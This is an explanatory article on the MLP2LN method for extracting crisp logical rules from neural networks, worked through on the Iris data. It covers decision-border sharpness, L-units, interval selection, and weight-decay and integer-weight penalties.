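# Extracting Logical Rules from Neural Networks: MLP2LN and Sharp Decision Borders

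## Multilayer perceptrons, logical rules and the aim of MLP2LN

MLP2LN, short for "multilayer perceptron to logical network", is a method of training a neural network so that a person can read its weights as logical rules. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network of simple computing units arranged in layers. It uses a list of numbers describing an object, such as a flower, a mushroom or a patient, to assign that object to a class. MLPs often classify well, but their many weights mean little to a human reader. MLP2LN changes the network during training until each remaining weight is +1 or −1 and each unit's output is practically 0 or 1. The network then amounts to a few IF-THEN statements. Włodzisław Duch, Rafał Adamczak and Krzysztof Grąbczewski developed the method from 1996 on at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, Poland. *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* (Duch, Adamczak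 and colleagues, 2000) describes it in detail.

### The Iris data

The Toruń group usually illustrated the method with the Iris data, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. They cover 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species: *Iris setosa*, *Iris versicolor* and *Iris virginica*. Four measurements in centimetres, accurate to 0.1 cm, describe each flower. They are the length and width of the sepals (the outer leaves that enclose the bud) and the length and width of the petals, written x₁ to x₄. The task is to name the species from the four numbers. Duch, in the tutorial *Understanding the data*, prints thirty of the flowers, among them these six:

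| Species | Sepal length x₁ | Sepal width x₂ | Petal length x₃ | Petal width x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| setosa | 5.1 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| setosa | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| versicolor | 6.1 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| versicolor | 6.3 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| virginica | 6.5 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| virginica | 4.9 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

Setosa is easy to recognise because, among the thirty flowers, its petals are at most 1.7 cm long, while those of the other two species are at least 3.3 cm. Versicolor and virginica overlap, and the last flower in the table, a virginica, has shorter petals than both versicolors above it. Even so, Iris is an easy problem, as Duch himself remarks. Dividing the range of each measurement into three parts happens to work well on it, so success on Iris alone is weak evidence for any method.

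### From the single neuron to the trained network

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold θ:

I = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + W_N x_N − θ

It then passes the result through an S-shaped function, most often the logistic function:

σ(I) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βI))

The output lies near 0 when the weighted sum is far below the threshold, equals 0.5 exactly at the threshold, and approaches 1 far above it. The slope β sets how steeply the output rises. At infinite slope, the logistic function becomes a step from 0 to 1.

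Suppose a neuron should output 1 for virginica and 0 for versicolor. We set its weights by hand to 1 for petal length, 1 for petal width and 0 for both sepal measurements, with a threshold of 6.5. For the first versicolor in the table, the weighted sum is 4.7 + 1.4 = 6.1, so I = −0.4, and with β = 1 the output is 0.40. For the first virginica, the sum is 7.1 and the output is 0.65. With β = 10, the outputs are 0.02 and 0.998. The neuron classifies both flowers the same way with either slope, but with the steeper one only a narrow range of sums gives intermediate outputs.

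In a multilayer perceptron, the inputs feed a first layer of such neurons, the hidden layer. Its outputs feed the next layer, and so on up to an output layer, which normally has one neuron for each class. The network predicts the class whose neuron has the largest output.

Training means finding weights and thresholds that make the outputs match the known classes. The usual measure of mismatch is the squared error

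E₀ = ½ Σ_p Σ_k (y_k − F_k)²

where p runs over the training objects and k over the output neurons, y_k is the desired output (1 for the right class, 0 for the others) and F_k is the actual one. Because the logistic function is smooth, one can calculate how E₀ changes with each weight and move every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For an output neuron the change in the weight on input xᵢ is

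ΔWᵢ = η δ xᵢ, with δ = (y − F) · βF(1 − F)

and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A hidden neuron has no desired output of its own. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, obtains its δ from the layer above by the chain rule of calculus: it multiplies the δ of each neuron above by the weight of the connection to it, sums these products, and multiplies the sum by βh(1 − h), where h is the hidden neuron's own output.

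The last virginica in the table shows one such step. Its weighted sum is 6.2, which puts it on the wrong side of the threshold with an output of 0.43. With η = 0.1, the rate that Duch and colleagues used at the start of their Iris run, the weights on petal length and petal width rise from 1 to 1.063 and 1.024, those on sepal length and sepal width rise from 0 to 0.069 and 0.035, and the threshold falls to 6.486. This raises the flower's output to 0.61, which puts it on the right side. But the same step raises the second versicolor's output from 0.45 to 0.67, so that flower is now misclassified. Training has to go through all the flowers many times to find weights that classify most of them correctly.

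A low error on the training data can still mislead. Duch, Setiono and Żurada (2004), in *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding*, warn that a model easily overfits when it has about as many parameters as there are data points, which means that it fits accidents of the sample and fails on new cases. An Iris network with ten hidden neurons and three outputs already has 83 weights and thresholds for 150 flowers. Regularisation is the common remedy. It adds to the error a penalty R(W) that depends on the weights alone:

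E = E₀ + λR(W)

The strength λ sets how much accuracy on the training data to give up for a smaller penalty. In the best-known form, weight decay, R is half the sum of the squared weights, so each training step also subtracts ηλW from every weight W. A weight shrinks towards zero unless it helps reduce the error, in which case it settles where the gradients of the error and the penalty cancel. MLP2LN uses two penalties of this kind and changes their strengths during training.

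### Decision borders and crisp rules

The decision border is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. For a single neuron, it lies where the output equals 0.5, which happens when the weighted sum equals the threshold. In the example above, the border is the line x₃ + x₄ = 6.5, which runs diagonally across a plot of petal length against petal width. With three inputs, the border of one neuron is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane. Changing β does not move the border. A hidden layer combines several such borders, and smooth neurons blend them into a curved one that can be very hard to describe in words.

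A crisp rule is an IF-THEN statement whose conditions are either true or false, with no degrees between. "If a mushroom smells fishy, it is poisonous" is a rule of this type. A true-or-false condition on one input, such as the fishy smell or "petal length is below 2.55 cm", goes by the name of linguistic variable in this literature. For continuous measurements each condition normally places the value in an interval, and the rule joins the conditions with AND:

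IF a₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ b₁ AND … AND a_N ≤ x_N ≤ b_N THEN class C

Such a rule covers a box in the space of inputs. The condition on x₃ restricts only petal length, so the points that satisfy it fill a slab between two parallel walls perpendicular to the x₃ axis. AND keeps only the points that lie in every slab. The slabs intersect in a rectangle when there are two inputs, an ordinary box when there are three, and what Duch and colleagues call a hyperrectangle when there are more. The box extends without limit along the axis of any input that has no condition, and in one direction along the axis of any input whose condition has only one bound.

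The network that Duch and colleagues trained on the Iris data in 2000 gave three rules:

- IF x₃ < 2.55 THEN setosa
- IF x₄ > 1.66 THEN virginica
- IF x₃ > 2.55 AND x₄ < 1.66 THEN versicolor

The rules classify all six flowers in the table correctly, including the virginica that the hand-made neuron's oblique border put on the wrong side. The first two rules overlap, since a flower with very short but very wide petals would satisfy both, though such a flower is unlikely. It is unclear how many of the 150 flowers the rules get wrong. The 2000 paper gives three errors for the network behind them, whereas Duch's tutorial gives six for thresholds of 2.5 and 1.65 cm. The measurements go only to 0.1 cm, so borders at 1.65 and 1.66 divide the flowers identically, and the two counts cannot both be right for the same rules. The tutorial also gives a set of rules that makes three errors, in which a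 petal longer than 4.95 cm also marks a flower as virginica, and the lower count probably belongs to rules of that kind.

Despite this contrast between curves and boxes, a neuron can compute a logical rule. Each of the two conditions in the versicolor rule can be coded as 1 when true and 0 when false. A step-function neuron with a weight of +1 on both conditions and a threshold of 1.5 then computes their AND, because the sum exceeds the threshold only when both are true. With a threshold of 0.5, it computes OR. Duch, Setiono and Żurada call this type of unit a logic neuron. An ordinary perceptron has arbitrary real weights instead of fixed ones and a smooth S-shaped function instead of a step. MLP2LN gradually turns a perceptron into a logic neuron, so that backpropagation can keep adjusting the weights during the conversion.

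### Two reasons for extracting rules

People who derive rules from a neural network may want to understand how a trained classifier, perhaps one already in use, reaches its decisions. Or they may want a simple description of the data and use the network only to find one. Duch and colleagues named both aims in 2000. Duch, Adamczak and Grąbczewski also separated them in their 2001 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*, *A new methodology of extraction, optimization and application of crisp and fuzzy logical rules*, and chose the second.

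The choice determines what counts as success. Rules that describe the data have to be accurate, few and stable, but they need not agree with an earlier network. *Logical rules extracted from data*, the group's web page, therefore presents its results dataset by dataset. Whether such rules also describe a network is a separate and harder question. Describing data well is also different from forecasting well. Duch, Setiono and Żurada argue that a black box with the best fit is satisfactory for predicting tomorrow's share prices, because only the prediction matters. In medicine or finance, people may need to inspect the reasoning before they rely on it, particularly for cases far from the training data, where a black box can behave unreasonably. Duch and his colleagues do not claim that rules are the only form of understanding. They note that experiments in cognitive psychology indicate that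 people sort natural objects by remembered examples and prototypes more than by logical definitions.

Duch and colleagues acknowledge that decision trees, which sort objects by a sequence of simple tests, are fast, accurate and easy to turn into rules. Their main reason for using a neural network to describe data instead is the way it handles continuous measurements. A network can find the thresholds of the linguistic variables at the same time as the rules that use them, and it tends to place its borders well away from the data on either side. The Iris rules are a small example, since 2.55 cm lies well clear of both the setosa petals and the rest. Only comparisons on harder data can show how much this advantage in choosing thresholds matters. Duch and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest crisp rules first and moving to more flexible ones, such as fuzzy rules, whose conditions hold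 to a degree, when good accuracy would take too many crisp rules.

### Toruń, Kyushu and the two versions of the method

Masumi Ishikawa, at the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan, had been working on a similar idea for some years. Ishikawa (1992), in *モジュール構造ニューラルネットワークの学習* ("Learning in neural networks with modular structure"), used what he called forgetting, a steady decay of the connection weights during training. Unnecessary connections fade out and leave a skeletal network. Ishikawa (1994), in *Structural learning and its applications to rule extraction*, applied the technique to the Iris data and to a database of mushrooms, both of which the Toruń group later used. In June 1996 he presented *Rule extraction by successive regularization* (Ishikawa, 1996), which generates a few dominant rules first and the exceptions in later stages, on the grounds that people prefer to interpret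 data that way. His project's *1996 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* lists three rules, each using at most three measurements, that account for 148 of the 150 irises. The full journal article, Ishikawa (2000), adds the recognition of promoters in DNA, the stretches where the reading of a gene begins.

The Toruń group presented its version at a conference in Houston in June 1997. *Extraction of crisp logical rules using constrained backpropagation networks* (Duch, Adamczak and Grąbczewski, 1997) combined weight decay with a second penalty that forces the remaining weights to +1 or −1, which lets a reader treat each neuron as a logical operation. This method also generated the most general rules first and the more specific ones afterwards. The paper reported 98.7% accuracy on the Iris data, again 148 flowers out of 150, from two rules with three conditions in all. Pruning a network to a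 skeleton and working from general rules to exceptions had both been published in Japan before the Houston paper. A journal article followed, *Extraction of Logical Rules from Neural Networks* (Duch, Adamczak and Grąbczewski, 1998). *Hybrid neural-global minimization method of logical rule extraction* (Duch, Adamczak and colleagues, 1999) then presented the constructive algorithm as C-MLP2LN and added a separate stage that optimises the rules after training. The papers of 2000 and 2001 gave fuller accounts.

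MLP2LN in the narrow sense starts from a large trained network and simplifies it until only logical operations remain. Duch and colleagues recommend it when the goal is to find rules for an existing network. C-MLP2LN, where the C stands for "constructive", starts with a single neuron for a class, trains it to cover the most common pattern, freezes its weights, and adds another neuron for the remaining cases. It trains only one neuron at a time, and the user doesn't have to guess the network's size in advance. Duch and colleagues report that this was frequently more than a hundred times faster than training a standard network, as well as more accurate, and most of their published rules come from it. On the Iris data one neuron per class was enough, so the finished network has no hidden layer.

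## Why rules need sharp, axis-parallel decision borders

The border of a crisp condition is sharp and perpendicular to one axis, while the borders of an ordinary perceptron are usually neither. For the condition "petal length is below 2.55 cm", the border is sharp because a petal of 2.5 cm satisfies the condition completely and a petal of 2.6 cm does not satisfy it at all. The border is perpendicular to the petal-length axis because the condition concerns only that measurement. Either property can occur without the other, since a very steep neuron may still have a diagonal border, and a fuzzy condition on one measurement has a soft border perpendicular to its axis. MLP2LN makes borders sharp by making its neurons steep, and it controls their orientation through the way it connects the neurons to the inputs.

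### Slope and the width of a border

A neuron with one input x, a weight of 1 and a threshold θ has the output

h = σ(x − θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − θ)))

At x = θ the exponent is zero, so the output is 0.5 and the border stays at θ for every value of β. The output reaches 0.9 when e^(−β(x − θ)) = 1/9, which gives x = θ + (ln 9)/β. By symmetry, it equals 0.1 at x = θ − (ln 9)/β. The output is not clearly 0 or 1 in the band between these two points, which is 2(ln 9)/β wide, or about 4.4/β.

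With β = 1, the band around the petal-length threshold of 2.55 cm runs from 0.35 to 4.75 cm. It contains 21 of the 30 flowers that Duch prints in *Understanding the data*, including every setosa and every versicolor. With β = 3, the band runs from 1.82 to 3.28 cm and contains none of the 30, because it fits in the gap between the setosa petals and the rest. Above β = 44, the band is narrower than 0.1 cm, the precision of the measurements.

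A larger weight has the same effect as a steeper slope, because β multiplies the weighted sum. A neuron with weight ±1 and slope β gives the same outputs as one with weight ±β, a threshold β times as large and a slope of 1. In 2000, Duch and colleagues accordingly described their final logical networks as having either extremely steep slopes or weights of ±10,000. Borders can therefore also sharpen while β stays fixed. In the Iris run of that year, the largest weight grew from about 4 to about 13 with β at 1. On a direct connection to a measurement, increasing the weight from 4 to 13 would narrow the band from 1.1 cm to 0.34 cm. Duch and colleagues plotted five contour lines of the network's output, for values around 0.5, at successive stages of this run. The lines start far apart and finally merge into one.

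The slope influences where training puts a neuron's border, although changing the slope of a finished neuron does not move the border. With a gentle slope, every flower in the training set contributes to the error and affects where the border goes. With a steep slope, only the flowers close to the border still have an effect, which is why MLP2LN raises the slope gradually during training.

### Rounded corners

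A rule with two conditions needs a corner, and a network of smooth neurons rounds it off. Suppose one hidden neuron tests whether x₁ is above 0 and another whether x₂ is above 0. Their outputs are h₁ = σ(x₁) and h₂ = σ(x₂). An output neuron with weights of +1 and a threshold of 1.5 joins them by AND. Its border lies where

h₁ + h₂ = 1.5

The rule "x₁ > 0 AND x₂ > 0" covers the whole upper right quarter of the plane, with its corner at the origin. On the diagonal, where x₁ = x₂ = x, both hidden outputs must equal 0.75 at the border. This gives 1 + e^(−βx) = 4/3, so e^(−βx) = 1/3 and

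x = ln 3/β

The border therefore crosses the diagonal at 1.1 when β = 1, at 0.11 when β = 10, and at 0.0011 when β = 1000. For the border as a whole, substituting the logistic function and rearranging gives

(1 + 3e^(−βx₁)) (1 + 3e^(−βx₂)) = 4

With β = 1, the border lies at x₁ = 0.19 when x₂ = 3 and at x₁ = 0.03 when x₂ = 5. The curve thus deviates most from the straight edges of the quarter plane near the corner and approaches them farther away. Since β appears only in the products βx₁ and βx₂, a steeper slope shrinks the curve towards the corner without changing its shape.

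A reader of the rule would mispredict the network's output in the region between the curve and the true corner. At β = 1, the point (0.5, 0.5) satisfies both conditions, but each hidden neuron outputs only 0.62. The sum of 1.24 is below the threshold, so the network rejects a point that the rule accepts. An OR, with a threshold of 0.5, can wrongly accept a point. At (−0.5, −0.5) neither condition holds, but the two outputs of 0.38 add up to 0.76, which exceeds the threshold.

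More conditions make the rounding slightly worse. An AND of n conditions has a threshold of n − 0.5, so on the diagonal each hidden output must reach 1 − 1/(2n), which puts the border at ln(2n − 1)/β. For four conditions this is 1.9/β. At β = 1, such distances are large for the Iris data, where petal width ranges only from 0.1 to 2.5 cm.

### Graded outputs and truth tables

One can read a neuron as a logical operation by listing which combinations of true and false inputs activate it. For example, when three hidden neurons connect with weights of +1 to an output neuron with a threshold of 1.5, there are eight combinations, and the output neuron is active in those with at least two hidden neurons on. This is an M-of-N rule, which requires at least M of N conditions to hold. Duch and colleagues describe such rules as quite natural for perceptrons, because a perceptron compares a weighted sum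 with a threshold.

The list covers every case only if each hidden output is 0 or 1. Three hidden neurons at 0.51 sum to 1.53 and pass the threshold of 1.5, although none of them is fully on. With four hidden neurons and the same threshold, outputs of 0.4 are enough, because they sum to 1.6 while all four conditions are false. The error can also go the other way. Outputs of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.05 sum to 1.45, so the neuron stays inactive even though two of three conditions hold. The network's answer therefore depends on the exact hidden outputs, which the rule does not mention, and not only on which of them are above 0.5.

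The logical reading is safe as long as the hidden neurons' outputs are close enough to 0 or 1. With N hidden neurons, weights of ±1 and a threshold halfway between two whole numbers, the sum has to be off by at least 0.5 before the answer changes. That cannot happen if every output is less than 1/(2N) away from 0 or 1. This tolerance is 0.17 for three neurons and 0.05 for ten. Whether a network meets it depends on the slope β and on where the data lie. A petal-length neuron with β = 3 gives outputs within 0.1 of 0 or 1 for all thirty printed irises, so for those flowers it is as good as a step function. But a new flower with a 2.4 cm petal would give an intermediate output. The range of measurements that produce intermediate outputs shrinks towards zero as β grows.

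### Oblique borders

Making a neuron's slope steeper does not change the orientation of its border. With several continuous inputs, the border is perpendicular to an axis only if exactly one weight is nonzero. The hand-made neuron of the previous section, which compared petal length plus petal width with 6.5 cm, therefore keeps its diagonal border however steep the slope. Restricting the weights to 0, +1 and −1 does not guarantee an axis-parallel border either. With two inputs, the border can then be either parallel to an axis or at 45 degrees to it.

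Such a border can be exactly right for the data. Duch and colleagues give the example of two classes that the condition x₁ + x₂ > 1 separates perfectly. One steep neuron computes it, but rules that test one input at a time can only approach the sloping line with a staircase of boxes. Suppose the points spread evenly over the square in which both inputs run from 0 to 1. The best single box, "x₁ > 1/3 AND x₂ > 1/3", puts a sixth of the points in the wrong class. Two boxes, "x₁ > 0.2 AND x₂ > 0.6" and "x₁ > 0.6 AND x₂ > 0.2", reduce this to a tenth. In general, the edge of k such boxes crosses the line back and forth and leaves at best 2k + 1 equal triangles between edge and line, whose total area is

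1 / (2(2k + 1))

Bringing the error below 1% takes 25 boxes. With three inputs the border is a sloping plane, and halving the error takes roughly four times as many boxes. Fuzzy rules built on single inputs have the same difficulty. Duch and colleagues remark that even a large number of crisp or fuzzy rules would describe these data poorly. In their 2004 review, they suggest that handling oblique data distributions may matter more for accuracy and simplicity than having softer borders.

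The only reason to avoid oblique borders is readability. Duch and colleagues compare rules on combined inputs to "mixing apples with oranges". A botanist can interpret the sum of a petal's length and width, but the sum of a patient's age and hormone level is meaningless, and its threshold changes with the units used for the hormone. The same trade-off applies to decision trees. Most test one input at each node, while oblique trees test a weighted sum of inputs. Oblique trees can be more compact, but each test is harder to understand.

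The case for axis-parallel borders is therefore strongest when the inputs are different kinds of quantity. As an exception for inputs of the same kind, MLP2LN can use an extra layer of aggregation units to add related measurements together before the rest of the network uses them. In *Understanding the data*, Duch recommends this only when rules on the original inputs have failed, and only for combinations that make sense. He also concedes that arbitrary oblique borders sometimes help.

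Some readable conditions involve several inputs at once. The 2004 review also considers rules such as "the object lies within a certain distance of a typical example", which may be easy to grasp. With ordinary distance, the border of such a rule is an ellipsoid, or a sphere if the inputs have comparable scales. With Chebyshev distance, which counts only the largest difference on any one input, the border is a box centred on the typical example. A box can therefore represent similarity to a typical example as well as a list of intervals.

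### How an L-unit makes an interval

MLP2LN obtains axis-parallel borders by passing each continuous input through its own L-units before combining it with other inputs. An L-unit, or linguistic unit, is a small group of neurons that turns one measurement into a linguistic variable. Its outputs go to R-units, the hidden neurons that combine linguistic variables into rules. Inputs that are already true or false go straight to the R-units. Duch, Adamczak and Grabczewski described this division early in the work, in *Constrained backpropagation for feature selection and extraction of logical rules*. Their network has some nodes for discovering linguistic features and others for discovering rules, and most of its weights must be 0 or ±1.

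The measurement x first goes to two neurons with separate biases. The output of one rises from 0 to 1 at x = b, and the output of the other rises at a higher value, x = b′. The L-unit then subtracts the second output from the first:

L(x) = σ(x − b) − σ(x − b′)

With steep slopes, both neurons output 0 when x is below b, so L is 0. Between b and b′, the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so L is 1. Above b′, both output 1, so their difference L is 0 again. L is therefore true exactly when x lies in the interval between the two biases.

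One of the rule sets in Duch's Iris tutorial requires a versicolor petal to be between 2.9 and 4.95 cm long. An L-unit for this interval has the following outputs:

| Flower | Petal length | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| setosa | 1.4 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0 |
| versicolor | 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1 |
| virginica | 5.1 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0 |

At β = 1 the unit barely distinguishes the versicolor from the virginica. Its output stays below 0.5 even for the versicolor, because the maximum for any petal length is 0.47. The output peaks in the middle of the interval, where it equals tanh(β(b′ − b)/4), so a narrow interval needs a steep slope. For the peak to reach 0.9, the slope β times the width of the interval must be about 5.9. This requires β = 2.9 for the versicolor interval and β = 29 for an interval of 0.2 cm.

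The product σ(x − b)(1 − σ(x − b′)) could replace the difference of the two sigmoids, and it corresponds directly to the logical statement "x is above b AND x is not above b′". Duch and colleagues note that the two forms are identical after normalisation. The difference equals the product times 1 − e^(−β(b′ − b)), a factor that does not depend on x and approaches 1 as the slope β grows. An L-unit therefore computes an AND of two one-sided conditions using only addition and subtraction, which an ordinary network can perform.

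Other choices of weights give three more functions. Let W₁ and W₂ be the weights from the measurement to the two neurons, and S₁ and S₂ the weights from the neurons to the output of the unit. Up to the way of writing the biases, the general form in the 2004 review by Duch and colleagues is

L(x) = S₁σ(W₁(x − b)) + S₂σ(W₂(x − b′))

| Function | W₁ | W₂ | S₁ | S₂ | True when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
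| Window | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | x is between b and b′ |
| Inverted window | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | x is below b or above b′ |
| Step up | +1 | any | +1 | 0 | x is above b |
| Step down | −1 | any | +1 | 0 | x is below b |

A window also turns into a step when one of its ends moves outside the range of the data. For example, if b′ is greater than the longest petal length in the sample, only the condition "above b" remains. The three Iris rules from 2000 contain only steps, such as "petal length is below 2.55 cm".

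The descriptions differ on which L-unit parameters training may change. In *Understanding the data*, Duch treats only the two biases as adjustable. In the 2000 Iris run, some L-unit weights shrank until Duch and colleagues could delete the connections, so training must have changed the weights too. Either way, each unit receives only one input, so no parameter values can tilt its border. The user normally creates one to three L-units for each continuous input. With too few, the rules may be inaccurate, while unnecessary units end up with zero weights and drop out.

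An L-unit determines the orientation of a border but not its sharpness. If an L-unit outputs 0.42, its condition is only partly true, and an R-unit that adds this output to that of another L-unit still produces a border with rounded corners, as any other neuron would. The network needs both separate connections and steep slopes to produce box-shaped decision regions.

### Choosing the intervals in advance

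A simpler way to get true-or-false conditions is to divide each measurement into intervals before training. One common method uses histograms, which show how many objects of each class fall into each small range of a measurement, and places borders where the most common class changes. The result depends on the width of the ranges, and a small sample leaves gaps in the histograms. Duch therefore smooths them by treating each flower as a bell-shaped spread of values, or more simply by adding a fraction of each flower to the neighbouring ranges. The histograms of different classes often overlap strongly, which makes it hard to decide where to put a border.

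For the Iris data, *Understanding the data* has the following division:

| Measurement | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 4.3–5.5 | above 5.5, to 6.1 | above 6.1, to 7.9 |
| Sepal width | 2.0–2.75 | above 2.75, to 3.2 | above 3.2, to 4.4 |
| Petal length | 1.0–2.0 | above 2.0, to 4.93 | above 4.93, to 6.9 |
| Petal width | 0.1–0.6 | above 0.6, to 1.7 | above 1.7, to 2.5 |

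Twelve true-or-false inputs replace the four measurements, reducing each flower to a four-word code. No training can separate flowers with the same code. According to the tutorial, three versicolors have the same codes as some virginicas, which limits any classifier on these inputs to 98% accuracy. Some of the Toruń papers report two versicolors instead of three.

Even the count of three is hard to reconcile with the intervals in the table. The virginica with measurements 4.9, 2.5, 4.5 and 1.7 has the code small, small, medium, medium, as do the versicolor with measurements 5.0, 2.0, 3.5 and 1.0 and two more of the ten versicolors that Duch prints. The rules later in the tutorial put the border for petal width at 1.65 cm instead of 1.7 cm, which removes the conflict, and the count is probably based on that border. Moving the border by half the measuring precision therefore determines whether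 the species of four of the thirty printed flowers can be told apart.

The number of intervals matters as well. Duch finds 13 conflicting flowers when he divides each measurement into two parts and 16 when he divides it into four. Four parts do worse than three, so their borders must be in different places, because cutting an existing interval in two can only separate flowers that shared a code. The position of the borders matters more here than their number. More intervals also mean more possible rules, since k intervals for each of N inputs make k^N combinations. The tutorial cites a fuzzy method by Nikola Kasabov that used five overlapping ranges for each Iris measurement and needed 104 rules with 368 conditions to reach 95% accuracy.

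Besides histograms, another way to divide inputs in advance is to use the separability of a split value, a criterion Duch and colleagues described in 2004. It favors the cut that separates the most pairs of objects from different classes and, among equally good cuts, the one that separates the fewest pairs from the same class. A cut at a petal length of 2.55 cm separates the 50 setosas from the 100 other flowers. This separates 5,000 of the 7,500 pairs of different species and no pairs of the same species. The method is fast because it examines one input at a time. But an input that looks useless alone can be essential in combination with another, for example when an object belongs to the class if exactly one of two measurements is high. The search then has to consider several inputs together.

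Intervals may also need to differ from rule to rule. Duch and colleagues point out that low pressure in a bicycle tyre is not the same as low pressure in a car or truck tyre. Dividing the values in advance gives "low" a single meaning for all rules, whereas L-units can provide several, with training adjusting each interval together with the rule that uses it.

On the Iris data, this flexibility improves accuracy slightly at most. A network trained on the twelve inputs from the histograms makes three errors, the minimum that Duch gives for that division. He counts five errors in one of his runs with L-units. With weaker constraints on the weights he gets two errors, but needs four rules with eleven conditions. The L-units have a clearer advantage in where they place the border. The histogram division sets the upper limit for small petals at 2.0 cm, only 0.3 cm above the longest setosa petal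 among the thirty but 1.3 cm below the shortest petal of the other species. Duch says this solution may be brittle because the border is too close to the data. Training with L-units put the border at 2.55 cm, which leaves about 0.8 cm on either side.

### Sharp answers where classes overlap

Duch and colleagues themselves object to sharp borders. A crisp rule in effect assigns each class a probability of 0 or 1, which they call "obviously wrong" where classes overlap, as versicolor and virginica do in the Iris data. Duch's tutorial compares a set of rules that classifies every flower in this overlap as virginica with a more cautious set that leaves some unclassified. The two sets differ on eleven flowers, eight virginicas and three versicolors. The first set treats all eleven as certain virginicas, but the estimated probability is 8/11, or about 73%, and even that is rough because there are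 so few flowers.

A sharp border also makes the answer sensitive to tiny changes in the input. With the border at 1.66 cm, a petal width of 1.6 cm indicates versicolor and one of 1.7 cm indicates virginica, provided the petal is too long for a setosa. These widths are adjacent marks on the ruler, so a flower whose true width is 1.65 cm could be recorded as either. A neuron with β = 10 would output 0.35 and 0.60 for the two widths, showing that both classifications are doubtful, while one with β = 1000 would output 0 and 1. Duch and colleagues warn that it may be dangerous to interpret a crisp rule without exploring alternative diagnoses when the input is close to a border.

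A gentle slope does not turn a neuron's outputs into probabilities either. With β = 1 and a threshold of 2.55 cm, a neuron for setosa outputs only 0.70 for a petal of 1.7 cm, although no other species in the sample has a petal nearly as short. This slope is too gentle and makes a clear case look doubtful, while too steep a slope has the opposite effect. How soft the border should be depends on how much the classes overlap and how accurate the measurements are, but neither determines which slope makes a network readable. Duch and colleagues therefore keep the rules crisp and calculate probabilities separately, from the uncertainty of the measurements.

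## Weight penalties and their relaxation during training

MLP2LN training uses one penalty to remove most of the connections and another to bring the remaining weights to +1 or −1, while the network must still classify the flowers. The penalties partly work against each other, so their strengths change during training, as does the slope β.

### The cost function

Duch and colleagues minimise the sum of three terms:

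E = ½ Σ_p Σ_k (y_k − F_k)² + (λ₁/2) Σ W² + (λ₂/2) Σ W²(W − 1)²(W + 1)²

The first term is the squared error on the training data. The second, with strength λ₁, is weight decay. The third, with strength λ₂, is the integer-weight penalty, which is zero only when every weight is 0, +1 or −1. The last two terms sum over all the weights of the network. However, the integer-weight penalty cannot apply to the biases of the L-units, because a border at 2.55 cm needs a non-integer bias.

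For weights of 0.9, −1 and 0.2, the sum of squares is 1.85 and the sum in the integer-weight penalty is 0.066. Rounding the weights to 1, −1 and 0 reduces the integer-weight sum to zero but raises the sum of squares to 2. Weight decay therefore opposes this last step towards a readable network, though only slightly in this example.

### How decay softens a border

Duch and colleagues explain the effect of decay by the shape of the logistic function. When the weights and thresholds are small, so is the weighted sum I, and near I = 0 the function is almost a straight line. With β = 1,

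σ(I) ≈ ½ + I/4

The straight-line approximation gives 0.75 at I = 1, where the true value is 0.73, and 1.5 at I = 4, where the true value is 0.98. A sum of straight-line functions is also a straight-line function, so a network whose hidden neurons all stay in the range where the approximation is close has a nearly straight border, however many neurons it has. Larger weights let the border bend. The sharp corners of a logical rule need very large weights or very steep slopes, but weight decay penalizes large weights.

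Duch and colleagues call this account "naive" and refer the reader to Christopher Bishop's textbook on neural networks for a better one. The usual refinement looks at the error near its minimum, where it is roughly a parabola in each direction of weight space. If the curvature in some direction is h, decay of strength λ₁ multiplies the best value in that direction by

h / (h + λ₁)

With λ₁ = 0.001, weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.1% along a direction with a curvature of 1 and by 91% along one with a curvature of 0.0001. It mainly affects directions that the data hardly determine, which is why it can prune a network without ruining it. This suggests that important weights stay fairly large.

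A simplified example gives an idea of the size of the conflict. Suppose that a neuron with β = 1 receives only petal length, and that all 150 flowers lie exactly 0.8 cm from its border, each on the correct side. Each flower then contributes ½(1 − σ(0.8W))² to the error. Without decay, a larger weight always lowers the error a little more, so W grows without limit. With decay, it stops where

150 · 0.8 · σ(1 − σ)² = λ₁W, with σ = σ(0.8W)

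| λ₁ | Weight W | Width of the band with outputs from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 8.8 | 0.5 cm |
| 0.001 | 6.2 | 0.7 cm |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.2 cm |
| 10 | 0.88 | 5.0 cm |

Decay softens the border, but making the decay a million times stronger reduces the weight only by a factor of ten. The error on a well-classified flower falls exponentially as the weight grows, so a relatively small reduction in the weight is enough to balance the stronger decay.

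A steeper slope weakens the conflict further. The sharpness of a border depends on the product βW. In terms of this product, the decay penalty is

(λ₁/2) W² = (λ₁/2β²) (βW)²

Raising β from 1 to 3 therefore has the same effect on sharpness as dividing λ₁ by nine. At β = 1000, the divisor is a million, so decay hardly limits sharpness. If the slope rises anyway, the values that the weights have to reach are a better reason for switching decay off than soft borders are.

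### The integer-weight penalty

For a single weight, the penalty is half the square of W(W² − 1), times λ₂. The derivative of W(W² − 1) is 3W² − 1, so the chain rule gives the gradient

λ₂ W(W² − 1)(3W² − 1)

The derivative of the penalty is zero at its minima, 0 and ±1, and at the local maxima between them, ±1/√3 (about ±0.577). If the data have no influence, a weight of 0.55 therefore falls to 0 and one of 0.60 rises to 1.

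Near zero, the gradient of the integer-weight penalty is approximately λ₂W, the same as that of weight decay with strength λ₂. Near 1 it is approximately 4λ₂(W − 1), so the penalty pulls nearby weights toward 1 four times as strongly as it pulls weights the same small distance from 0 toward 0. A penalty can also be read as a prior belief about the weights, with less probable values penalized more. Weight decay then corresponds to a single bell curve around zero, and the integer-weight penalty to three peaks, with those at ±1 about half as wide as the one at 0.

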